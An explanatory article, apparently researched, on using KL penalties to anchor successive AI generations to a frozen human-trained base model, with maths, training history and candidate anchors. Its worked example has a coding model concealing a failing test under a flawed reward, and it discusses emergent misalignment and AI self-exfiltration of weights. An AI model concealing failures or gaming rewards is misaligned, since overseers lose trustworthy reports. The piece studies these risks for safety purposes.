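# Regularizing Successive AI Generations Toward an Original Human-Trained Base Model

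## What would it mean to anchor every AI generation to one human-trained model?

Developers now use existing language models to write training examples, grade answers and run parts of the training for new models. Each new model therefore reflects human writing a little less, and earlier models and automated scores a little more. One proposed safeguard is to freeze a single early model, trained mostly on text that people wrote, and penalize every later model for diverging from this anchor. No one has published a test of the idea across a full succession of frontier models, so the evidence comes from mathematics, single training runs and related systems.

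The proposal uses standard parts of language model training. A language model starts as a base model, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers teach it to do so in post-training, usually with supervised fine-tuning on example answers followed by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts human preferences or from an automatic check such as a software test. In both cases it is a proxy reward, meaning that it only approximates what the designers want. A model that scores well in ways they did not want is reward hacking.

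Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs given an input. During RL they often keep a second, frozen policy alongside the one in training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes this reference model as typically a snapshot taken after supervised fine-tuning and before any RL. It is used only to compute the probability it assigns to each token the model in training has produced. Computing these probabilities still takes a full pass through the network for every answer, which requires a lot of compute at scale.

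The proposal uses existing methods but changes the reference model from a recent snapshot to the original base model. The base model would remain the reference for every generation, meaning every full round of building a successor.

### KL divergence and its two directions

The standard measure of how far a model has moved from its reference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs,

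KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

This is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output is under P than under Q. It is measured in nats, equals zero when the two distributions match, and has no upper limit. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how to estimate it in practice. The model in training writes an answer, both models assign a log-probability to each token, and the differences are added up. Small differences per token can therefore produce a large divergence over a long answer.

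Suppose a coding model finishes a task with one test still failing and can either report the failure or conceal it. The reference model conceals it 1% of the time, and the new model, after RL, conceals it half the time. With the new model as the first argument, the KL divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.99), about 1.61 nats. With the reference as the first argument, it is 0.99·ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.5), about 0.64 nats.

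The order of the two models in a KL divergence matters because the first distribution supplies the samples. KL(new‖reference), or reverse KL, is large when the new model often does things the reference rarely does. KL(reference‖new), or forward KL, is large when the new model rarely does things the reference often does. RL penalties normally use reverse KL. Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning amounts to minimizing forward KL, which pushes a model to cover everything in the target distribution, whereas a model under reverse KL can settle on part of it.

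This asymmetry matters for an anchor. With the example reversed, so that the reference does each of two things half the time and the new model does the first 99% of the time, reverse KL is only 0.64 nats. Dropping the second behavior altogether would raise it only to 0.69. Yet if the new model gave any probability to a behavior that has zero probability under the reference, reverse KL would be infinite. The usual penalty is therefore good at keeping out behavior foreign to the reference but rather bad at preserving behavior the reference had, which is a problem if the fear is that later generations will lose something human.

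### What the penalty does to a model

With π for the model in training, π₀ for the reference and r for the reward, the standard objective is to maximize

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where E[r] is the average reward of the model's outputs and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from what happens without the second term. The best possible policy then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. A better reward does not cure this. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a language model that could produce only one sentence. They call the failure distribution collapse, and they point to reports of it from translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation, where it shows up as repetitive and less fluent text.

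With the penalty in place the objective has an exact solution:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To find the best policy, we write the KL term as the average of ln π(x) − ln π₀(x) and divide the objective by −β, which turns maximizing into minimizing. We then minimize the average of ln π(x) − ln π₀(x) − r(x)/β. The last two terms equal −ln π*(x) − ln Z, so the average is KL(π‖π*) − ln Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

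The solution multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Two outputs with equal reward keep the same relative odds they had in the reference, and an output with zero probability in the reference still has zero probability.

How firmly the KL penalty holds a model depends on β. Suppose that concealing the failed test earns one unit more reward than reporting it. At β = 1, the optimal rate of concealment rises from 1% to 2.7%. At β = 0.2 it is 60%, and at β = 0.1 it is 99.6%. We therefore learn little from the fact that a developer uses a KL penalty unless we also know how β compares with the rewards at stake.

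Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the same reading, with the pretrained model as the prior. Under a strong penalty the update is modest, while under a very weak one the reward counts as nearly established truth. If every generation were anchored to one human-trained model, each would start from the same prior, distilled from human text, and update it on its own evidence. If developers instead penalize each generation only against its predecessor, each posterior becomes the next prior, and the evidence accumulates across generations, along with any errors in the rewards.

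All of this describes an optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not explain some patterns seen in actual training runs and is of little use in choosing β.

### How the penalty arose

The early work used the penalty to keep outputs sensible, not to protect values across generations. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network to continue melodies, then used RL to teach it rules of music theory. Because the rules didn't fully describe good music, the team kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network and penalized divergence from it. They also tested the method on strings that encode drug-like molecules. They noted that an older method, Ψ-learning, used the policy from the previous iteration as its prior, so the choice between a fixed and a moving reference predates large language models.

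In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of samples, then used RL to optimize the language model against it. The reference was the pretrained model, which was given extra training on a corpus of books for the tasks that involved style. The penalty was meant to keep outputs varied, coherent, on topic and within the range where the reward model was valid. Without it, the model they trained for positive sentiment produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

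"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used loose constraints on divergence from the base model. For 24-token continuations, it aimed for 6 nats of divergence in one task and 10 in another. For summaries, it used β = 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of one. At β = 0.1, the closed-form solution multiplies the odds of an output by about 22,000 for each standard deviation of extra reward.

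An accident in the same project shows a limit of using human text as a safeguard. A bug flipped signs in the code, so the model optimized for negative sentiment while the penalty still kept its output close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced only that kind of text, whatever the prompt. The penalty kept the output fluent but did not prevent the explicit content, because people write sexually explicit text too.

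A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) penalized divergence from a model they had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, rather than from the base model. They used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single mode and to keep outputs close to the reward model's training data. Neither purpose requires a long-term reference. Today, according to Lambert, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier RL checkpoint. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds that a fixed reference is common, typically the initial model of the run, but lists several recipes that update the reference during training.

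*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that strengthening the explicit penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping the run earlier, and its remaining RL runs set the penalty to zero. The paper warns that this result may depend on the training settings. Still, it shows that developers have little reason to keep the penalty once text stays coherent without it.

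### Quantilization

AI safety researchers separately developed a similar method. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes Jessica Taylor's proposal for agents that optimize only to a limited degree. Taylor worried that an agent that picks the highest-scoring action will find whatever extreme action the scoring rule failed to exclude. A quantilizer instead starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 10% for a 0.1-quantilizer).

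Anchoring to a human-trained model can limit the harm from optimizing a flawed score, even if nobody knows what the flaw is. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) formalizes this with a quantilizer, which selects any action with at most 1/q times its probability in the base distribution. If a person would do something disastrous once in a million tries, a 0.1-quantilizer based on that person does it at most once in a hundred thousand. Its expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution, provided that unmodeled effects can only be costs. Carey proves that the guarantee fails when the score leaves out large benefits as well as harms. In tests on three simple control and video-game tasks, quantilizers beat full optimizers on the true objective but clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one task.

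MIRI also notes that an agent with limited ambitions might still build an unlimited maximizer and hand the task to it, a risk that matters for systems that build other systems. A quantilizer will rarely do this if such delegation is rare in the base distribution. This protection therefore depends on the choice of that distribution, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave badly when they face the same choice repeatedly.

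Contributors to online alignment forums have pointed out that the KL penalty resembles quantilization. They argue that RL with a penalty against a pretrained model does what quantilization aims to do, which is to optimize only a bounded amount from a distribution known to be reasonably safe. They add that the field arrived at this by accident, because outputs became incoherent without the penalty. Since the safety benefit was accidental, nothing ensures that it will survive the next change in training methods. For example, developers can run many stages of RL, each penalized only against the stage before, and every stage will produce sensible text while the models drift away from the original distribution.

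The argument about accident is sound, but a KL penalty is less like a quantilizer than it first looks. A quantilizer caps the increase in every action's probability, while a KL penalty limits only an average across actions. A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from its base distribution, and it keeps the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster at or below one in a hundred thousand. Another policy with the same divergence could cause the disaster about 20% of the time. The penalized objective produces that second policy if the disastrous action earns one unit more reward than every other action and β is about 0.08. An anchor based on KL divergence also keeps the policy near its base distribution, but it provides the quantilizer's guarantee only when the rewards are small relative to β.

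### The proposal: two forms, three schemes

In its first form, the proposal adds −β·KL(π‖π₀) to the reward whenever developers train a new generation with RL, where π₀ is the original base model. Ordinary RL starts from a copy of the reference model, so the divergence begins at zero. A second or third generation would start some distance from the original base model, so the penalty would be nonzero from the first step.

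The second form uses distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's output probabilities. The original base model would be the teacher. In older versions, the student learns from text the teacher generated, while in on-policy distillation the student generates the text and the teacher scores it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that this gives the student feedback on every token of its own text, whereas supervised fine-tuning gives feedback on every token of someone else's text and RL gives only sparse feedback on the model's own text. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that using reverse KL discourages responses that are unlikely under the teacher.

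That is the same quantity as the KL penalty. LMSYS (2026) describes a training framework called Miles in which one reverse-KL signal can be used for pure distillation, with the task reward set to zero, or added to a task reward to work alongside RL. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) shows that on-policy distillation equals KL-penalized RL with β = 1 and a reward equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the reference model's. However, the optimum of pure distillation from the original base model is that model itself, so a successor that reached it would have gained nothing. Distillation therefore makes sense as an anchor only if it is mixed with other rewards, limited to some kinds of prompt, or used as a short corrective stage after RL.

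Neither form specifies which earlier model each generation is regularized toward. The table gives the penalty for generation n, with reward rₙ, and the policy that maximizes the objective, omitting the normalizing constant.

| Scheme | Penalty | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | β·KL(πₙ‖π₀) | π₀ · exp(rₙ/β) |
| Chained reference | β·KL(πₙ‖πₙ₋₁) | πₙ₋₁ · exp(rₙ/β) |
| Both at once | α·KL(πₙ‖πₙ₋₁) + β·KL(πₙ‖π₀) | πₙ₋₁^(α/(α+β)) · π₀^(β/(α+β)) · exp(rₙ/(α+β)) |

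Under a fixed reference, the optimal policy for generation ten depends on generation nine only through generation nine's influence on the reward. This is appealing for safety, but it also means that the tenth model's reward must again outweigh the penalty for every departure from the original. A chained reference lets each generation keep what the last one learned, but the limit loosens as the chain grows. If every round uses the same reward and penalty strength β and converges fully, the optimum in round i matches that of a single penalty of strength β/i against the first reference, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes for resets within one training run. The combined scheme starts from a weighted geometric average of the predecessor and the original. It allows some inheritance while keeping a constant pull toward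 the human-trained model, but developers have to choose two penalty strengths instead of one.

The question has become pressing because AI systems now do parts of post-training, including research on how to align their successors. When people wrote the examples and chose the rewards, each round drew on new human judgment, and a reference model only had to stabilize one run. As models take over those tasks, an error in one generation can shape the data and rewards of the next. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor for a small version of this problem. An 8-billion-parameter model revised its own answers for up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, and the monitor measured drift from the initial model so that small changes would add up. Scores rose by 18.3% in coding but only 3.8% in truthfulness, where drift was also highest. Drift trended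 upward on 68 tasks and stayed flat or fell on the other 121. The model was never retrained between cycles, and the paper reports its convergence rate as both 27.5% and 91.5%, so the figures are weak evidence about successive generations of trained models. The use of a fixed starting point carries over directly, but an anchor would have to oppose drift during training, not just measure it.

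## Which model could serve as the anchor, and what human values does it carry?

A developer that froze its newest base model today might not get an anchor trained mostly on human writing, because pretraining data now includes AI-written text. Crawlers collect some of it from the web, and developers generate some of it on purpose.

### How much AI text enters pretraining

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center ran an AI detector over about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for pretraining (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 2026). In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages that went online after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was over a third. The detector makes mistakes, but it flagged only about 1% of .com pages before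 ChatGPT, so false alarms cannot explain the rise. The choice of source matters a lot, since in early 2026 the detector flagged about 9% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) gives a higher estimate from the firm Graphite, which used a different detector on 65,000 web addresses and counted articles. AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024, and the two then stayed roughly level.

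AI writing habits are visible in web text. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes appear about twice as often on the web as in 2023, and that the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" has nearly tripled. A new base model trained on this text learns these habits.

Some models probably get more of their synthetic text through the deliberate route. Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, learned from 17 trillion tokens sampled from a 20-trillion-token mix. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it. About 6.5 trillion came from rephrasing web documents, for instance by turning a page into questions and answers or making its tone more like a teacher's. The team does not give the synthetic share of the final mix, but if all 8 trillion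 tokens went in, it was about 40%. The facts in a rephrased page still come from a person, but a model supplies the wording and emphasis, which matters here because a KL penalty acts on the probabilities of particular wordings.

Other developers use far less synthetic data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes open models trained first on 5.9 trillion tokens of what the team calls natural data, such as web pages, academic PDFs and code. Synthetic mathematics sets are added in a later stage of only 100 billion tokens. Even the natural data can contain AI-written pages if crawlers collected them after 2022.

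This makes pretraining itself a source of drift. If developers pretrain a new base model for each generation and use it as the reference, the reference still moves, because each new crawl contains more text written by earlier models. The coding model that conceals a failed test half the time was 1.61 nats from a reference that rarely does so. If a later base model had learned this behavior from AI-written text and concealed failures 30% of the time, the coding model would be only 0.09 nats from it. These numbers are hypothetical, and the measurements of web text cannot show whether values have shifted in this way as well as punctuation. The measurements are still a reason to freeze one model as the anchor rather than use each generation's own base model.

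### The candidates

The simplest candidate is a base model from before chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, with 1.55 billion parameters, is free to download, but OpenAI never released its training text. EleutherAI's Pythia models, from 2023, are easier to inspect. They have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection from 2020.

The OLMo team documents its training data more fully. *OLMo* (2024) explains that developers often release a model without its pretraining data, which makes it hard to study how the data shaped the model. The team therefore built and published its own corpus, which *Dolma* (2024) describes as three trillion tokens of English from web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedias. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) presents OLMo 2, which comes in sizes up to 32 billion parameters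 and was released with its weights, data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Late in pretraining, the team introduces a specialized data mix that raises capability on many tasks. Anyone who considers that mix too far from ordinary human writing can use an earlier checkpoint as the anchor.

Another approach is to train only on text from before a chosen date. Researchers in finance do this to keep the events a model must forecast out of its training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish models, lists several families of such models, including ChronoGPT, with one model for every year from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT, with twelve small models whose cutoffs run from 2011 to 2022. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest models with yearly cutoffs since 2000 have 4 billion parameters. That is tiny by current standards, but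 a developer could train a much larger model on archived text from before November 2022. That text would cover the modern world and include almost nothing written by a chatbot.

The historical models have much earlier cutoffs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. No AI system wrote any of the original documents, but some modern information still reaches the models. Talkie contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany because its filter missed some later text. Modern software also introduces errors when it transcribes scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text from conventional scanning software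 learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI-based scanners make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts.

Historical models are also weak. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short passage, guessing would score 25%. Luo and colleagues measured 36.1% for TypewriterLM, 49.8% for talkie and 48.8% for the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Qwen3-4B, a modern base model with 4 billion parameters, scored 65.9%. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Talkie did worse on average, though removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, both sets of weights are public, so researchers could compare the two as anchors while keeping almost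 everything except the training text constant.

| Candidate | Largest size (parameters) | Training text | Main limits as an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | Web text, no later than 2019 | Very weak; nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the text |
| Pythia | 12 billion | About 300 billion tokens from the Pile | Little text by current standards |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | Fully public mix | Specialized data late in pretraining |
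| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 5.9 trillion "natural" tokens, then smaller special mixes | Some synthetic data; web pages may include AI text |
| Models with yearly cutoffs | 4 billion | About 100 billion tokens per year | Small |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens, cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | Small; historical attitudes |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens from before 1931 | Leaks, scanning errors, historical attitudes |
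| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, 1700–1913 | Weaker still; almost all library books |

There is also a practical obstacle, because the usual penalty works only if both models divide text into the same tokens. TypewriterLM has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, learned from historical text, while Trinity Large has 200,000. Either every successor keeps the anchor's vocabulary or someone has to translate between the two vocabularies. An old model may also be too weak to evaluate a far more capable successor's work.

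### Who keeps the weights

Open models have an advantage here. Once many people hold copies, no single company can lose the anchor or quietly replace it.

Whether a closed model's weights are preserved depends on its developer. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the possibility that models have morally relevant interests, but not long-run anchoring. The promise doesn't cover a raw base model that served only as the starting point for a released one, unless that counts as significant internal use. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full deprecation process, according to Anthropic's *An update on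 our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. When the policy came out, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that it went further than anything at other AI labs.

*On model weight preservation* argues that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model could be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or the AI itself might copy them out. This is a serious objection to a promise to preserve every future model, but it has much less force against keeping one old base model whose capabilities newer public models have long surpassed.

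### What a base model has learned from people

A base model has to imitate cruel and dishonest writers as well as kind ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examines where the bad characters come from in emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. The team studied four open-weight models with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into distinct features, and found that misalignment training strengthens features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening single features by hand made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team also searched a million documents from a public pretraining corpus for the text behind these features and found stories about villains and domination.

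People wrote such stories long before there were chatbots, so an early cutoff would not remove them. However, the team found that text on the right themes was not enough to cause emergent misalignment. The structure of the responses or phrasing typical of AI models also played an important part. So the villainous behavior seems to originate in human text, and something about the later training data helps bring it out. Its origin in human text is troubling for an anchor because the base model then gives the behavior some probability, and a reward that favors it can amplify it while the KL divergence from the base model stays finite.

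The values a base model expresses also depend on what kind of document the prompt resembles, so it doesn't have a single set. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested base models on questions such as whether an AI that designs its successor should make it adopt the developers' goals or preserve the AI's own. Results depended heavily on the prompt, and some wordings pushed models strongly toward whichever option was in a particular position, so the team averaged over several wordings and both answer orders. Developers who anchor to a base model therefore have to decide which prompts to measure the divergence on, and that choice partly determines which human writers the successor stays close to.

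### How human-like are base models?

The largest comparison with human behavior comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, and measured how much probability each model assigned to what each participant did. They tested base models and post-trained versions from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The base model predicted participants' behavior better than its post-trained counterpart in almost every comparison. The gap was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models.

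In the Qwen family, the base models' advantage over instruction-tuned models in predicting human responses grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models also became better at predicting human responses with each generation, which complicates the case for an old anchor. If AI text in pretraining is making base models less human, either the effect has so far been too small to show on this measure or improvements in training have outweighed it.

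The measure also covers much that has nothing to do with values, such as an experiment in which participants judged whether strings like "bunkpunk" were English words. Games in which people can cheat, punish and cooperate are more relevant to values. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. For each decision, it gave the model the history of the game and recorded the probability of each choice, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. The base model's probabilities correlated better with the human choices in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Its advantage was still about five to one when both models received the same prompt format.

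The result reversed when there was no history to react to. Post-trained models won by about four to one on one-shot games and two to one on choices between lotteries, and they did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches a model the behavior people approve of, while the base model retains more of how people behave, including bluffing and retaliation.

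Shapira and colleagues cite two earlier findings about opinions. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that training on human feedback narrows the range of a model's opinions toward those of particular groups, and Suh and colleagues (2025) found that post-trained models are far worse than base models at predicting survey opinions when given no examples.

Even if a model predicts people better in general, which people it reflects depends on who wrote its training text, whose writing survived and who collected it. Books from Harvard Library's collections make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's corpus. Talkie's corpus comes from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases, almost all in English. Its developers warn that the model reflects the culture and values of those texts and can produce offensive output. A successor anchored to Talkie would be more or less free of AI influence, but the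 penalty would pull it toward the attitudes of people who got into print before 1931. Web text includes many more kinds of writer, but it overrepresents people who write a lot online.

### A raw base model or an instruction-trained reference?

Developers could freeze the raw base model as the reference, or a version already trained to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The choice matters a great deal for safety because the KL penalty discourages later models from departing from the reference's behavior.

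Anchoring to a raw base model works against any behavior that people had to teach the model. Suppose the raw model declines a dangerous request 5% of the time, an instruction-trained version declines it 95% of the time, and the designers want 99%. A model that meets the target diverges from the raw model by 2.91 nats but from the trained one by only 0.02. Now suppose a flawed reward in a later generation favors compliance, and the successor falls back to declining 5% of the time. The raw anchor applies no penalty because the successor again matches the base model on this request, while the instruction-trained anchor applies a penalty of 2.65 nats.

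This is a strong argument for using the instruction-trained model as the reference, and the findings of Shapira and colleagues strengthen it. If we want successors to keep to what people endorse on reflection, a model that predicts retaliation more accurately is not the obvious standard.

The raw model's defenders can answer that an instruction-trained reference carries one developer's judgment, from one year, into every later generation. If that judgment was wrong or too narrow, the penalty makes it harder to correct. The anchor also can't restore the range of opinion that post-training removed. The raw model at least keeps the disagreement among the people who wrote its training text, and later developers can draw on it.

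Instruction training also tends to bring AI text back in. Levine and colleagues took their first training examples for talkie from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to avoid modern influence. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge to improve its instruction-following, and later trained talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier, smaller version trained this way wrote in lists, like a modern chatbot. If a model meant to reflect 1930 cannot learn to converse without picking up a chatbot's style, an ordinary instruction-tuned model is a doubtful record of human preferences.

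Luo and colleagues found a partial way around this. They accepted a training response only if its words came from a historical source passage, apart from a short list of function words, and they kept the first training set to 1,000 examples to limit drift from the base model. Claude Opus still wrote the instructions for those responses. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a model called Centaur on human choices in psychology experiments, and it predicted people's behavior better than its base model did even on new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations. Whether post-training makes a model less human-like therefore depends on what developers train it on.

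A possible compromise is therefore to take a base model whose training data ends before November 2022 and give it a modest amount of instruction training on requests and answers written by people. Stiennon and colleagues used a similar reference model, fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Covering honesty, refusals and the treatment of other people would take far more writing than summaries did, and someone would still have to choose the writers.

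## How far can models drift if each generation is anchored only to the last?

A frozen base model anchors later generations only while developers keep measuring them against it. In practice, developers usually use a recent model as the reference. If each generation is penalized only for diverging from its predecessor, the models can eventually drift to whatever behavior earns the highest reward, even if each step is small. This is a mathematical result that assumes training reaches its optimum. The experiments with moving references cover only single runs or a few rounds on small models, and in several of them the moving reference produced a better model than a fixed one.

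### How rewards add up along a chain

Under a chained reference, the optimum for generation n is πₙ ∝ πₙ₋₁ · exp(rₙ/β), where ∝ means "proportional to" and leaves out the normalizing constant. The predecessor πₙ₋₁ came from the same formula, so we can substitute it:

πₙ ∝ πₙ₋₂ · exp(rₙ₋₁/β) · exp(rₙ/β)

Repeating this back to the original base model gives

πₙ ∝ π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/β)

The exponent still includes, at full weight, every reward that any generation trained on. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives this formula for a model that handles images and text and is trained in stages, with a new reference after each stage.

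If the reward r is the same in every generation, the exponent is n·r/β, which is why n generations are equivalent to a single run at β/n, as noted earlier. For example, ten generations at β = 1 produce the same model as one generation at β = 0.1. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves the same equivalence for repeated rounds within one run, and *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) notes the accumulation in diffusion models, which generate images.

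*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* shows that after n exact rounds with the same reward, the average reward falls short of the maximum by at most β·ln(C)/n. Here C is the number of answers the base model would have to write, on average, to produce one with the top score. The paper presents this as an advantage, because a strong penalty makes each round easy to solve and the resets let many easy rounds add up to a full optimum. But this is a problem for anyone who distrusts the reward, since doubling β only doubles the number of generations it takes to get equally close to that optimum.

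Real training won't follow the formula exactly. The paper proves that its guarantee still holds when rounds are imperfect, but the error it allows per round shrinks faster than the inverse square of the number of rounds. For ten rounds and C = 100, each round would have to come within about half a millionth of a nat of its exact optimum. A new generation with new data and a new architecture will miss by far more than that. So the formula describes only the drift that the reward causes. Training errors cause further drift, which becomes part of the next generation's starting point under a chained reference.

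### Fixed and mixed references

If every generation is anchored to the original model, how far it drifts depends only on the current reward. Generation fifty is therefore no further from the original than generation one if the reward stays the same. If rewards span a range R and the KL penalty has weight β, the relative odds of two outputs can't differ from the original model's by more than a factor of exp(R/β), no matter how many generations are trained.

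That bound depends on the reward staying within its range, which is not guaranteed when earlier models do the grading. Suppose a behavior starts with a reward advantage of 1, and each generation, when grading its successor, adds c times its own shift toward the behavior. Let tₙ be generation n's shift, measured as the change in log-odds since the original. At β = 1, tₙ = 1 + c·tₙ₋₁. With c = 0.5 the shift levels off at 2. With c = 1 it grows by one every generation, as in a chain, and with a larger c it grows exponentially. This grading rule is invented for illustration, and nobody knows what c would be for real models. But it shows that drift can accumulate despite a fixed reference if the reward can keep growing, so developers would have to fix the scale of the reward as well as the reference.

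In the mixed scheme, with a penalty of strength α toward the predecessor and β toward the original, the shift follows

tₙ = (α·tₙ₋₁ + rₙ)/(α + β)

With a constant reward this becomes

tₙ = (r/β) · (1 − (α/(α+β))ⁿ)

The last factor approaches one as n grows, so the limit is π₀ · exp(r/β). This limit depends on β, the strength of the penalty for diverging from the original model, but not on α, the strength of the penalty for diverging from the predecessor. Changing α affects only how quickly the models approach the limit. With α = β = 0.5, each generation covers half the remaining distance. With α = 9.5 and β = 0.5, it covers a twentieth.

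If the rewards change over time, the weight of an old reward shrinks with each generation to α/(α+β) of its previous value. Old mistakes fade as a result, as we want, but useful skills fade too unless some part of the later rewards still supports them. The inheritance that the mixed scheme allows is therefore temporary.

### A worked example

In the earlier coding example, the original model conceals a failing test 1% of the time, and a flawed reward gives concealment one unit more than an honest report. The table shows how often the optimal model conceals the failure. The chained and fixed schemes use β = 1, and the mixed scheme splits the same total strength equally, with α = β = 0.5.

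| Generation | Chained | Fixed | Mixed | Chained: KL from predecessor (nats) | Chained: KL from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 2.7% | 6.6% | 0.12 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 0.003 | 4.56 |

Each generation in the chain moves at most about 0.12 nats from its predecessor, but the tenth is 4.56 nats from the original. That is close to the 4.61 nats for a model that always conceals failures.

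At these settings, making the behavior ten thousand times rarer in the original model delays its spread by only nine generations. A behavior that starts at 1% passes 50% in the fifth generation, and one that starts at one in a million passes 50% in the fourteenth.

The schemes differ most after someone notices the problem. Suppose the developers correct the reward after ten generations, so that concealment no longer earns anything extra. With the fixed reference, the next model again conceals only 1% of failures. With the mixed one, the rate falls from 6.9% to 2.7% and then continues toward 1%. The next chained model still conceals 99.6%, because the KL penalty keeps it close to a reference that conceals failures and the new reward doesn't penalize concealment. The developers can undo the damage only if they have found the flaw, and they must then penalize concealment in the reward, either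 at the same strength for ten generations or much more heavily all at once.

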